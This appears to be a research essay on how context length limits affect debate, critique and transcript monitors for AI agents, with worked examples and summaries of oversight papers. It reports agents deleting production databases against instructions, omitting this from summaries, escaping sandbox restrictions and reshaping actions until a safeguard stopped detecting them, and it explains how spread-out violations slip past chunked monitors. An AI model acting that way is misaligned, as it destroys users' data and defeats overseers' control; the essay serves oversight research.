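# How context length limits affect debate, critique and agent transcript review

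## What overseers read and how much of it there is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Most proposed methods put a reader at the end of the process. In a debate, two language models (or two people) argue over a question and a judge decides who is right. In critique, a model criticizes an answer, another model may criticize the criticism, and someone then judges the result. In transcript monitoring, a model called a monitor reads the record of what an AI agent did and flags anything harmful or unauthorized. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, and act over many steps.

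All of these methods depend on how well the reader uses the record, and records are getting longer. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and found that performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly. This decline is now commonly called context rot, and it happens even when the input fits in the model's context window. An oversight method that does well on short records may therefore do badly on long ones. This matters because, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors have become the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally.

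### One session, three readers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair the sign-up page of a company's website and says in the first message not to change the production database, which holds the live customer records. The session runs for most of a day. About halfway through, a test keeps failing, and the agent runs a command that deletes several hundred rows from that database. The test then passes. The agent works on the page for a few more hours and reports in its final summary that the page is fixed, without mentioning the database.

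Something close to this happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the running system. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). People notice losses on that scale, but they might not notice a few hundred missing rows, and then whoever reads the agent's record would have to catch the loss.

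A debate judge might never see the session. Instead, two debaters with the full transcript would argue over whether the agent changed the production database. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports similar debates about short stories that the judges had not read. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Model judges can get similar material. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge's prompt for reading-comprehension questions contains the question, two answers and the debate, with a tag on each quotation to show whether it matches the article word for word. For the database session, the judge would get perhaps a page of text, in which one debater might quote the delete command and the other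 a line suggesting that the command ran on a test copy. If neither quotes the line that would settle the question, the judge has no way to find it.

Some debate protocols show the judge the material being debated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles, and its judge sees the problem and the proposed answer as well as the speeches. Under that format, the judge would receive the whole coding session in addition to the arguments. So whether a long session means a long judging task depends on the protocol.

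The reader of a critique chain starts from an answer, which here could be the agent's closing summary. A critic model might object that the summary omits a command that touched the live database. The agent replies that the command was part of a routine test, and the critic may respond again. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training models with feedback from other models, labels such sequences by speaker, with A for the answer alone, AB for an answer and critique, and ABA when a reply follows. These chains are short, and their length depends little on the length of the session. But critics sometimes report problems that do not exist, as Elasky and colleagues note from earlier work, so a careful reader has to go back to the long transcript to check whether the command is there.

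A transcript monitor reads the session itself, or part of it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describe monitors that review an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its written reasoning, or both. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a monitor more formally, with three components. The view determines which part of the transcript the monitor reads, and the cadence determines at which messages it gives a score. The scoring function produces the score, which in that paper is a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, and a rating at or above a chosen threshold sends the case for audit.

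Each component could determine what happens to the database. A monitor shown only the agent's actions gets the delete command but not the reasoning that led to it. A monitor that scores only the finished session can't raise an alarm until the rows are gone. If the threshold is 8, a score of 7 on the delete command triggers no response.

### How long the records are

Models read text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The software company Plannotator lists context windows of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than a million for the leading models of 2026.

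Effective context length is the longest input on which a model still performs a given task at a stated level. It is usually shorter than the model's context window. It depends on the task and the level required, so a model has no single effective context length. For example, a monitor with a million-token window might find an exact phrase anywhere in it, but catch at least 90% of subtle changes to a database only in sessions of up to 100,000 tokens. Its effective context length for catching those changes at a 90% rate would be 100,000 tokens.

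The records used in research on debate are far shorter than any of these limits. The sessions that Michael and colleagues collected averaged about 1,000 words, or 1,300 tokens, and the stories they were based on averaged about 6,300 tokens. A judge given both would read fewer than 8,000 tokens on average.

Coding agents produce more, though the amount varies. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) follows agents on programming tasks and tries to predict failure at seven points between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens into a run. Nearly all the runs were still going at 20,000 tokens. Working sessions can be much longer. Martin and Roger write in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely contain one longer than 100,000. Monitors therefore often have to read transcripts at least five times as long as those on which researchers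 have tested them.

The longest case here comes from *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to demonstrate a package for laying out long runs on a timeline. An agent received a research brief and had to produce a finished machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and gave parts of the job to 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text. The main agent produced the other 11%, about 1.4 million tokens, which is still more than a one-million-token window holds. The run also went through eight context compactions, in which software shortens the older material in an agent's context to make room for new work. A monitor given the complete transcript would therefore have to read far more text than the agent had in its context at any one moment.

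| Record | Length in tokens | Time to read at 250 words a minute | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate about a short story | about 1,300 | 4 minutes | Michael and colleagues |
| The short story itself | about 6,300 | 20 minutes | Michael and colleagues |
| Coding runs on set tasks, at the points of measurement | 5,000 to 60,000 | 15 minutes to 3 hours | *Continue or Restart?* |
| Transcripts in earlier monitoring benchmarks | rarely over 100,000 | up to 5 hours | Martin and Roger |
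| Transcripts of coding agents | often over 500,000 | over 25 hours | Martin and Roger |
| One AI research evaluation | almost 13 million | about 650 hours | Pilditch and colleagues |

These reading times are rough, because code and logs contain fewer ordinary words per token than prose and people don't read them at an even pace. But they do explain why the reader is so often a model. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts, and that the work requires scarce expertise because a reviewer has to connect events far apart in a transcript.

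### What a monitor can catch

A monitor's recall is the share of real violations it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions and 20 of them contain a violation like the deleted rows. A monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 18 of the 20, along with about 200 of the 9,980 harmless sessions. Someone then has to look through about 218 transcripts to find the 18. A higher threshold for flagging would shorten that list but might drop some of the 18.

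Timing complicates recall. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, *t\** stands for the first message at which the score reaches the threshold, and is infinite if that never happens. Recall is then the probability that *t\** is finite, given that the transcript contains a violation:

P(*t\** < ∞ | violation) = ρ(early) + ρ(timed) + ρ(late)

The three terms on the right separate alarms that come too early, in time and too late, and the benchmark rewards those that come in time. A monitor that flags the database session in the evening gets full credit under plain recall but none under the timed part. A late alarm is still useful for an investigation after the fact.

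How hard a violation is to catch also depends on how the evidence for it is spread across the transcript. A reader can recognize a local violation from a short stretch. For example, if the agent types a command that deletes customer rows from a database named "production", a few lines are enough to raise suspicion. Those lines and the user's instruction are together enough to establish the violation.

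In a variation of this story, the agent edits a settings file early in the session so that the name "test" points to the live database. Three hundred steps later, it runs an ordinary clean-up script on "test". Each step looks harmless by itself, because developers routinely edit settings files and clearing out a test database is good practice. This is a spread-out violation, which a reader can recognize only by combining steps that are far apart. Here, the reader must connect the two steps and remember the first message.

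The boundary depends partly on what the reader gets along with the excerpt. Without the user's first message, even the delete command is ambiguous, since many users do ask for rows to be deleted. When several agents work together, related events can be even further apart. In the research evaluation, Pilditch and colleagues counted 922 times that one session accessed a file another had written, across 131 sessions. A settings change in one of those sessions could cause damage in another, and a reader who saw only one of the two would see nothing wrong.

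### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the record does not fit in the monitor's context window. If a monitor with a one-million-token window is given a 13-million-token record, the software either returns an error, which is easy to notice, or shortens the record. If it drops or condenses the oldest part without notice, the monitor's input may no longer contain the user's instruction about the database or any sign that it existed.

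In the second failure, the record fits in the context window but the monitor misses the evidence. For example, the window might hold all 600,000 tokens of the database session, including the delete command, but the monitor's verdict doesn't take that command into account. Martin and Roger report that leading models miss evidence in this way, more often when the dangerous action follows a long stretch of harmless work.

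A monitor can also find the evidence but fail to combine it. When asked, it can quote both the edited line in the settings file and the clean-up script, but it rates each as routine and gives the session a low score. One way to distinguish this from a plain miss is to have the monitor list its evidence before it gives a verdict. A prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on weaker models that monitor stronger ones, requires at least ten quotations from the agent's actions alongside a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the quotations include both relevant lines and the score is still 5, the monitor found the evidence but failed to infer what the lines meant together.

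A monitor's output doesn't show whether it missed a line or a connection. A monitor returns the same 1 out of 10 whether it has used every line of a harmless session or overlooked the delete command, and its explanation can be fluent in both cases. Pilditch and colleagues warn that model judges can overstate their confidence and that their errors can be hard to verify. When they had one model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity, all five labels agreed in 81.7% of cases, but they note that this agreement does not make the labels correct. Asking a monitor again is therefore of limited help, since it will give consistent answers if it overlooks the same line on every reading. Human judges can be overconfident too. Those in the study by Michael and colleagues were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they felt most sure.

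Ordinary use rarely reveals these misses. Reviewers discover false positives when they open flagged transcripts, but missed violations sit among the thousands of sessions that nobody opens, so a company cannot calculate its monitor's recall from the flags alone. It has to plant violations in transcripts and count how many the monitor catches, and a test on short transcripts is weak evidence of recall on long ones.

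People who work on oversight disagree about how to review long records. Some think a single capable model should read the whole record, because only a reader who sees all of it can connect an instruction in the first message to a command the agent runs hours later. Others think several readers should divide the record and someone should combine their findings, because models are more reliable on short stretches than on long ones. Still others think length is not the main problem, because a monitor that lacks the right rule, or the right information to compare against, will miss a violation even in a two-line exchange.

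## The case for one model reading the whole record

The argument for a single reader starts from cases where every step is acceptable but the outcome is not. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a paper on how agents break rules over several steps, gives a simple example. An agent may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval, and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second.

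Suppose the agent does this in a 400,000-token session while fitting out a new office. It buys a lamp at token 40,000, a keyboard at token 210,000 and some shelves at token 390,000, with hours of emails and price comparisons in between. The company splits the transcript into four pieces of 100,000 tokens and gives each to a separate reader, along with both rules. Three readers each see one $90 purchase, and the other sees none. All four correctly report no violation in their piece. The session gets a low score whether the company takes the highest of their scores or the average.

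A more capable model would do no better on any of these pieces, because none of them contains the total. Developers can train a model that has the whole transcript to overlook fewer purchases, but no training would let a model use a purchase that isn't in the text it is given.

The company could tell its readers to flag every purchase close to $100, but if 500 sessions a month include such a purchase and only ten of them break the daily limit, the readers would also flag 490 harmless sessions. Larger pieces help up to a point. If the record is cut every *c* tokens from a random starting point, two steps *d* tokens apart land in the same piece with probability 1 − *d*/*c* when *d* is smaller than *c*, and never otherwise. With pieces of 100,000 tokens, two steps 30,000 tokens apart stay together 70% of the time, and two steps 170,000 tokens apart never do. Overlapping the pieces raises the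 70% but doesn't help when the steps are farther apart than the length of a piece.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) has a formal version of the argument. It treats a run as a trace τ of actions *a* and observations *o*, and defines safety drift as a case where

safe(*a*ₜ | *context*ₜ) = true for every step *t*, yet τ as a whole violates a safety property.

For example, reading an internal document is safe and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email can leak them. Almost by definition, a monitor that scores each step independently cannot detect this. The traces in the paper's experiments typically had only 2 to 25 steps, so the problem doesn't require a long record. A longer record makes it worse because related steps are less likely to fall within the same excerpt.

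A person with a harmful aim can also deliberately split it into requests that each look plausible, so that the aim becomes apparent only over the full interaction, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out. The paper's defense re-encodes the whole trajectory before each new action, so it can still stop the agent because of something that happened earlier.

### Limits that software can check

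The purchase example is a weak argument for a whole-record reader because a few lines of code would solve it. The payment system in *APEX* (2026) adds each new request to what the agent has already spent that day and blocks the request if the sum exceeds the daily budget, so nobody has to read the record. *Compositional Policy Violations* recommends the same kind of fix, a check on the total where there had only been checks on single purchases.

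A running total works when someone knows in advance which quantity to add up. In the session where the agent made "test" point to the live database, there was nothing to add up. A program could have tracked what "test" referred to, but only if its author had expected that change. Even a known limit can fail. *Compositional Policy Violations* describes threshold laundering, in which a workflow computes the total correctly but checks it too early. People who favor a single reader can accept running totals for every written limit and still want a model to look for the combinations that nobody listed.

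The model also has to reason about the record it receives. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compares guardrails, which are checks that can stop an agent's actions. On the benchmark's hardest risk score, where lower is better, fixed rules for single steps scored 1.00. Rules with access to the run so far, but no way to infer the combined effect of the earlier steps, scored 0.92. GuardAgent, which reasons about the trajectory, scored 0.39. Access to the earlier steps therefore helped little without reasoning about them. A general model judge scored 0.67, so some of GuardAgent's advantage over the rules probably comes simply from using a language model.

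Developers can ask a monitor for this kind of reasoning directly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts its monitor to check whether a planned sequence contains something concerning "even if individual steps appear reasonable on the surface". The monitor writes out its thoughts before giving a score from 0 to 100, which the prompt suggests treating as a probability. In the purchase example, a monitor that followed this prompt would have a reason to add up the three amounts before deciding each was fine.

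### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company came to review whole trajectories after trouble with one of its own models. OpenAI had given limited internal access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

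In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published its work. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, so it changed its approach until the safeguard no longer detected what it was doing.

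OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed this behavior. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further and changed how it monitored the model. Its earlier controls dealt with single actions, blocking disallowed ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. In OpenAI's words, the question for a monitor becomes "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The new monitor reads the entire trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

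The incidents are weaker support for a single reader than this change suggests. In the first, a reader needed to see both the user's instruction and the upload, but a company can attach the user's instructions to every excerpt. In the second, the model said in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was taking these steps to get around the safeguard. A reader with a short excerpt containing those comments could probably have flagged it. The case for reading everything is stronger when a model takes the same steps without commenting on them, because the steps are then the only evidence.

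To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. It did not publish the number of cases, the monitor's recall or its false positive rate. The replays did not exactly match the original runs, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. The company also reported no comparison with a monitor that read the same runs in pieces, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the whole trajectory.

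One of the misses is awkward for the view because a reader could recognize the danger from one line. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, although the command timed out before it ran. The monitor may have noticed the command and considered it minor, but the example suggests that a monitor with the full trajectory can still let a local violation through.

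OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but it covers only what the company observed. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt legitimate work less often. The company has kept the approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the production monitor for its September model sees the inputs, the reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. By October, this kind of review was part of a system with several layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes.

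### Why forgetting might be a training problem

In the July report, OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model remained aligned through longer runs. The company gave no figures for either the decline or the improvement.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also describes this weakness, which it calls catastrophic forgetting, and lists it as a failure of agents in several kinds of work. A web agent told "new only" may stop applying the instruction as the session goes on. An agent working in an operating system may forget an early safety requirement and do something irreversible. A database agent can lose a constraint that still matters to its later decisions, as may have happened in the sign-up page session.

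People who favor a single reader think OpenAI's result suggests that models forget because of how developers have trained them. If forgetting were an unavoidable result of processing long inputs, training on the task should not have helped much. A model that has rarely needed an instruction from hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier has had little chance to learn to use one, and developers can train it to do so. Later models fit this explanation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that earlier models sometimes treated a new user message as a new goal and lost the original constraints, and that Astra is better at keeping them. Astra also scored 96.3% on a retrieval test at 512,000 to a million tokens, against 73.8% for its predecessor.

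The finding about instructions concerns the agent doing the work, though, and the argument works only if it also holds for the monitor. The two jobs overlap, since an agent has to remember the user's first message when it types a command hours later, and a monitor has to connect the two. Developers could fine-tune a monitor on long transcripts with known violations, just as they train an agent on long tasks. But the monitor's job is harder in one respect, because it must also notice which ordinary step, such as an edit to a settings file, will turn out to matter. Real violations of this kind are rare, so most of the training examples would have to be artificial, and a monitor could learn to catch those without getting better at catching real ones.

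Training also can't recover information that is missing from a model's input. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, reports a campaign in which a wrong setting made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history fail, so the software kept only a short fragment. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. More training on those runs would have taught the agents to cope with the loss, but would not have restored the missing history. Likewise, training a monitor on shortened transcripts would not restore what was cut from them.

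For this reason, the view is most plausible for records that fit in the context window. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that longer contexts and better models only raise the limit, because the whole task will always be longer than the context. That may be too pessimistic about most coding sessions, which fit in a million-token window, but it is already true of the 13-million-token research run. One response is to let the model search the record instead of holding all of it at once. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. A monitor could do the same. It would still be one model with access to the whole record, but it would no longer read everything together, and it could miss a step it did not search for.

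### What to expect if the view is right

If long-context failure is a training problem, a monitor trained for the task should have steady recall as transcripts get longer. The comparison has to use the same false positive rate at every length. Otherwise, a monitor could keep its recall at 90% by flagging long transcripts more readily. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 10% would add about 800 false alarms.

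So for each transcript length *L*, a tester chooses a threshold τ(*L*) at which the monitor flags a fixed share of harmless transcripts, say 2%, and then measures

*R*(*L*) = P(score ≥ τ(*L*) | violation, length *L*).

Before training, *R*(*L*) may well fall as *L* grows, but after training it should be roughly flat, at least up to the context window. The tester should plant the same violations at every length and vary only the amount of harmless work around them, because longer sessions might otherwise contain violations that are harder to detect.

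The result would be less clear if a monitor trained on transcripts of up to 200,000 tokens did equally well at every length up to that limit but worse at 800,000. Training would have increased its effective context length, but its performance would still decline on longer transcripts. Someone who favors a single reader could reply that developers should train on longer transcripts, which is reasonable as long as they can keep producing such transcripts faster than agents' sessions grow.

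Moving the three $90 purchases further apart allows a more direct comparison with readers who divide the record. Once no two purchases fall in the same piece, separate readers who score only their own pieces cannot distinguish this session from a harmless one with $90 purchases in the same places but on different days. If such harmless sessions make up the comparison set, and the readers flag 2% of them, they should catch only about 2% of the violations. A well-trained model with the whole transcript should catch about as many as it did when the purchases were close together.

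## The case for dividing the record among readers

People who favor dividing the record would say that the company in the purchase example divided it badly. It asked each of four readers whether their piece broke a rule, when it could have asked how much the agent spent in it. Three would have answered $90 and one $0, and whoever added up the answers would have seen that the $270 total is over the daily limit. A reader with only part of a record can still contribute to a judgment about all of it if someone asks the right questions and combines the answers properly.

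This view is older than long context windows. The researchers who proposed debate and similar methods in 2018 were thinking of a human reader, who might have a few minutes for material that would take weeks to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers questions that come with a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet attached. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. In both proposals the human looks only at small parts of the material. Ought (2019), a research non-profit, ran experiments in which judges could read only 650 characters.

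### How a debate follows one path

In the 2018 version of debate, two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The method assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a judge that saw six pixels was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

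The judge doesn't need to read much because the debaters argue about one claim at a time. Suppose Alice claims the agent spent $180 in the 400,000-token session, but Bob knows it spent $270.

1. Alice has to say how much the agent spent in each half of the session. She says $90 and $90.
2. Bob knows that the agent bought both the keyboard and the shelves in the second half, so he disputes that figure. They drop the first half.
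3. Alice splits the second half into $90 for the third quarter of the session and nothing for the last quarter. Bob disputes the last quarter.
4. After ten halvings, they disagree about a passage of roughly 400 tokens. Alice has said that the agent spent nothing there, and the judge reads an order for $90 of shelves.

Until the last step, the judge only has to check that Alice's two figures add up to her previous one. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to dispute. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers, and in the last step the judge checks whether a single number is prime.

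All the claims that Alice might have to defend form a tree, with the total at the top and single passages at the bottom. The debate follows one path down it. A tree that splits in two at every level reaches 2^*d* passages after *d* levels, so 20 levels are enough for about a million passages. At 500 tokens each, those passages would together be 40 times as long as the 13-million-token research run. If the debaters wrote 100 tokens at each level, the judge would read 2,000 tokens of argument and one passage. Doubling the length of the record would add only one more level.

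Irving and colleagues imagine the same approach for a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater names the lemma that contains the first mistake, and the two argue about smaller and smaller steps until a judge who doesn't know the field can check a single inference. They expected this to make readers uneasy, since the judge might not understand most of the words. They also considered a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Such a judge is still powerful in theory, but they thought people restricted this way might make more mistakes.

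The procedure saves the judge from reading the record, but not Bob. He has to know that the shelves are in the second half.

### What the complexity result assumes

To find out how much a limited judge could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can answer only the questions in the class P. If one model may offer evidence *x*, *H* can also handle the class NP, where the answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. A second model can then offer a rebuttal, so that Alice needs a statement that survives every reply. With more turns, the answer is yes if

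∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is a statement such that" and ∀ means "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

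The result requires optimal play, so both debaters must find the best possible statement at every turn, however much computation that takes. The judge must apply *H* without error, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The statements must also stay reasonably short. When debaters reveal parts of a document, the judge needs to know that those parts are genuine. For a transcript, software can easily confirm this by checking quotations against the record.

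Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to achieve it. The theorem also doesn't show that a judge can avoid reading most of a long transcript, because a polynomial-time judge has enough time to read all of it if it is part of the question. The halving procedure does show that a judge can skip most of the record, but only for claims that combine by a simple rule such as addition. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the procedure works when the judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence together.

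In the session where "test" came to mean the live database, there is no total to split. Bob could still win by quoting two passages, the edit to the settings file and the clean-up script 300 steps later. The judge would read just a few lines, but only because Bob had already connected the two passages.

### Helpers instead of opponents

In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person *H* has assistants rather than two opposing debaters. *H* receives a question too hard to answer directly and asks a series of subquestions. Copies of a model *X* answer them, and *H* combines the answers. The researchers then train *X* to produce the combined answer by itself. This makes *X* a better assistant in the next round, so *H* and the copies together can answer slightly harder questions.

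When a question comes with a long document, *H* doesn't have to read all of it, because splitting a question often requires less knowledge than answering it. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small algorithmic puzzles. One was to work out where an item ends up after someone shuffles a set of 64 items in the same way *k* times. With σ for a single shuffle, the question splits like this:

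σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)).

To find where an item is after 32 shuffles, *H* asks where it is after 16 and then where that position leads after another 16. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. For each puzzle, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real tasks well.

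After this training, *X* reads the whole document and answers without subquestions, possibly using a method that has little to do with how *H* divided the problem. So amplification divides the supervision but produces a single reader, and people who favor one model for the whole record could use it to train that model.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018) describes a stricter division, in which each person works alone on one question for perhaps 15 minutes. Each person can ask subquestions, which other people answer under the same conditions. A question can include a pointer to a text, so someone can ask about a whole book without copying it into the question.

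The project page for Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a scenario in which a person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each of whom also has 15 minutes and another 100 assistants. That makes 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work. At 250 words a minute, each person could read about 5,000 tokens, so 2,600 of them could read the 13-million-token run. The harder task would be deciding what to ask, because the people higher up would not have read the run.

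Ought expected particular difficulty with problems that people solve by building up concepts over time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Reviewing a long coding session may be partly like this. A reader who has spent several hours on one project has some idea of what its settings files normally look like, unlike a stranger with a 15-minute excerpt. In a small experiment, Ought (2020) showed participants one step of an argument about a movie review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could distinguish some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones by finding implausible steps.

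### Summarizing books in pieces

The largest early test of dividing a text came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens. Their training books averaged over 100,000 words, or more than 130,000 tokens. The procedure was simple:

1. If the text is short enough, summarize it.
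2. If not, cut it into pieces and summarize each in order, including as many of the earlier summaries as fit.
3. Join the new summaries into one text and go back to step 1.

Each summary was roughly five to ten times shorter than its source. If the factor is eight, three rounds of summarizing reduce 130,000 tokens to about 250. The people who trained the model wrote or compared summaries for one step at a time and judged each only against the text the model had received for that step, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

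Wu and colleagues then had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but the average score was well below that of summaries written by people. A model trained only on the opening of each book, typically 10 to 13 passages and one summary that combined them, did about as well on full books as a model trained on every level of summary, which supports the idea that total length matters little.

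Summaries of full books received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. If each level keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three levels 73% of the time.

Dividing the text caused some errors. Given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model summarized a request for the heroine's hand for a dance as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. A summary of a coding session could omit an edit to a settings file for the same reason.

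A million-token window can now hold about seven books of average length for that training set, so models no longer need this procedure to read a novel. It is still relevant to records like the 13-million-token run.

### Errors that nobody can find

The main objection to debate came from people trying to make it work. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

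To make an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough plausible false claims to support a wrong conclusion. They don't need to know which claims are false.

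A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that it has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without locating a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to distinguish from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

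A short path gives Bob no advantage if he has to guess which half to dispute at each level. If a million passages contain one error and he guesses at each of 20 levels, he reaches the error with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, which is about the same as choosing a passage at random. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computation and can always find the error. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to work only for a class called MA, roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check in full.

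On a long transcript, Bob could end up in the same position without any cryptography. He might notice that several hundred rows are missing at the end of the database session but fail to find the command that deleted them, because he overlooks things in a 600,000-token input. The judge would still have very little to read, and the outcome would depend on how well Bob handles long inputs.

### Replacing the search with estimates

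*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* presents a protocol in which honest debaters with limited computation can win, but they must write out the full argument in steps that a person can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until the last round, which is settled by human judgment. Alice earns more when Bob's error is larger and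 she has predicted its direction. She can also earn rewards during the debate if his new probabilities conflict with his earlier ones.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to choose a subclaim to attack, and Alice would win nine times out of ten after a single round.

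The guarantee depends on how sensitive the main claim is to errors in the subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result, which gives ρ = 4. If the claim instead needs all of *q* subclaims to be true, then ρ = *q*. For a debate with *d* levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

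- an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and
- a prover who answers correctly with probability *p* can expect at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

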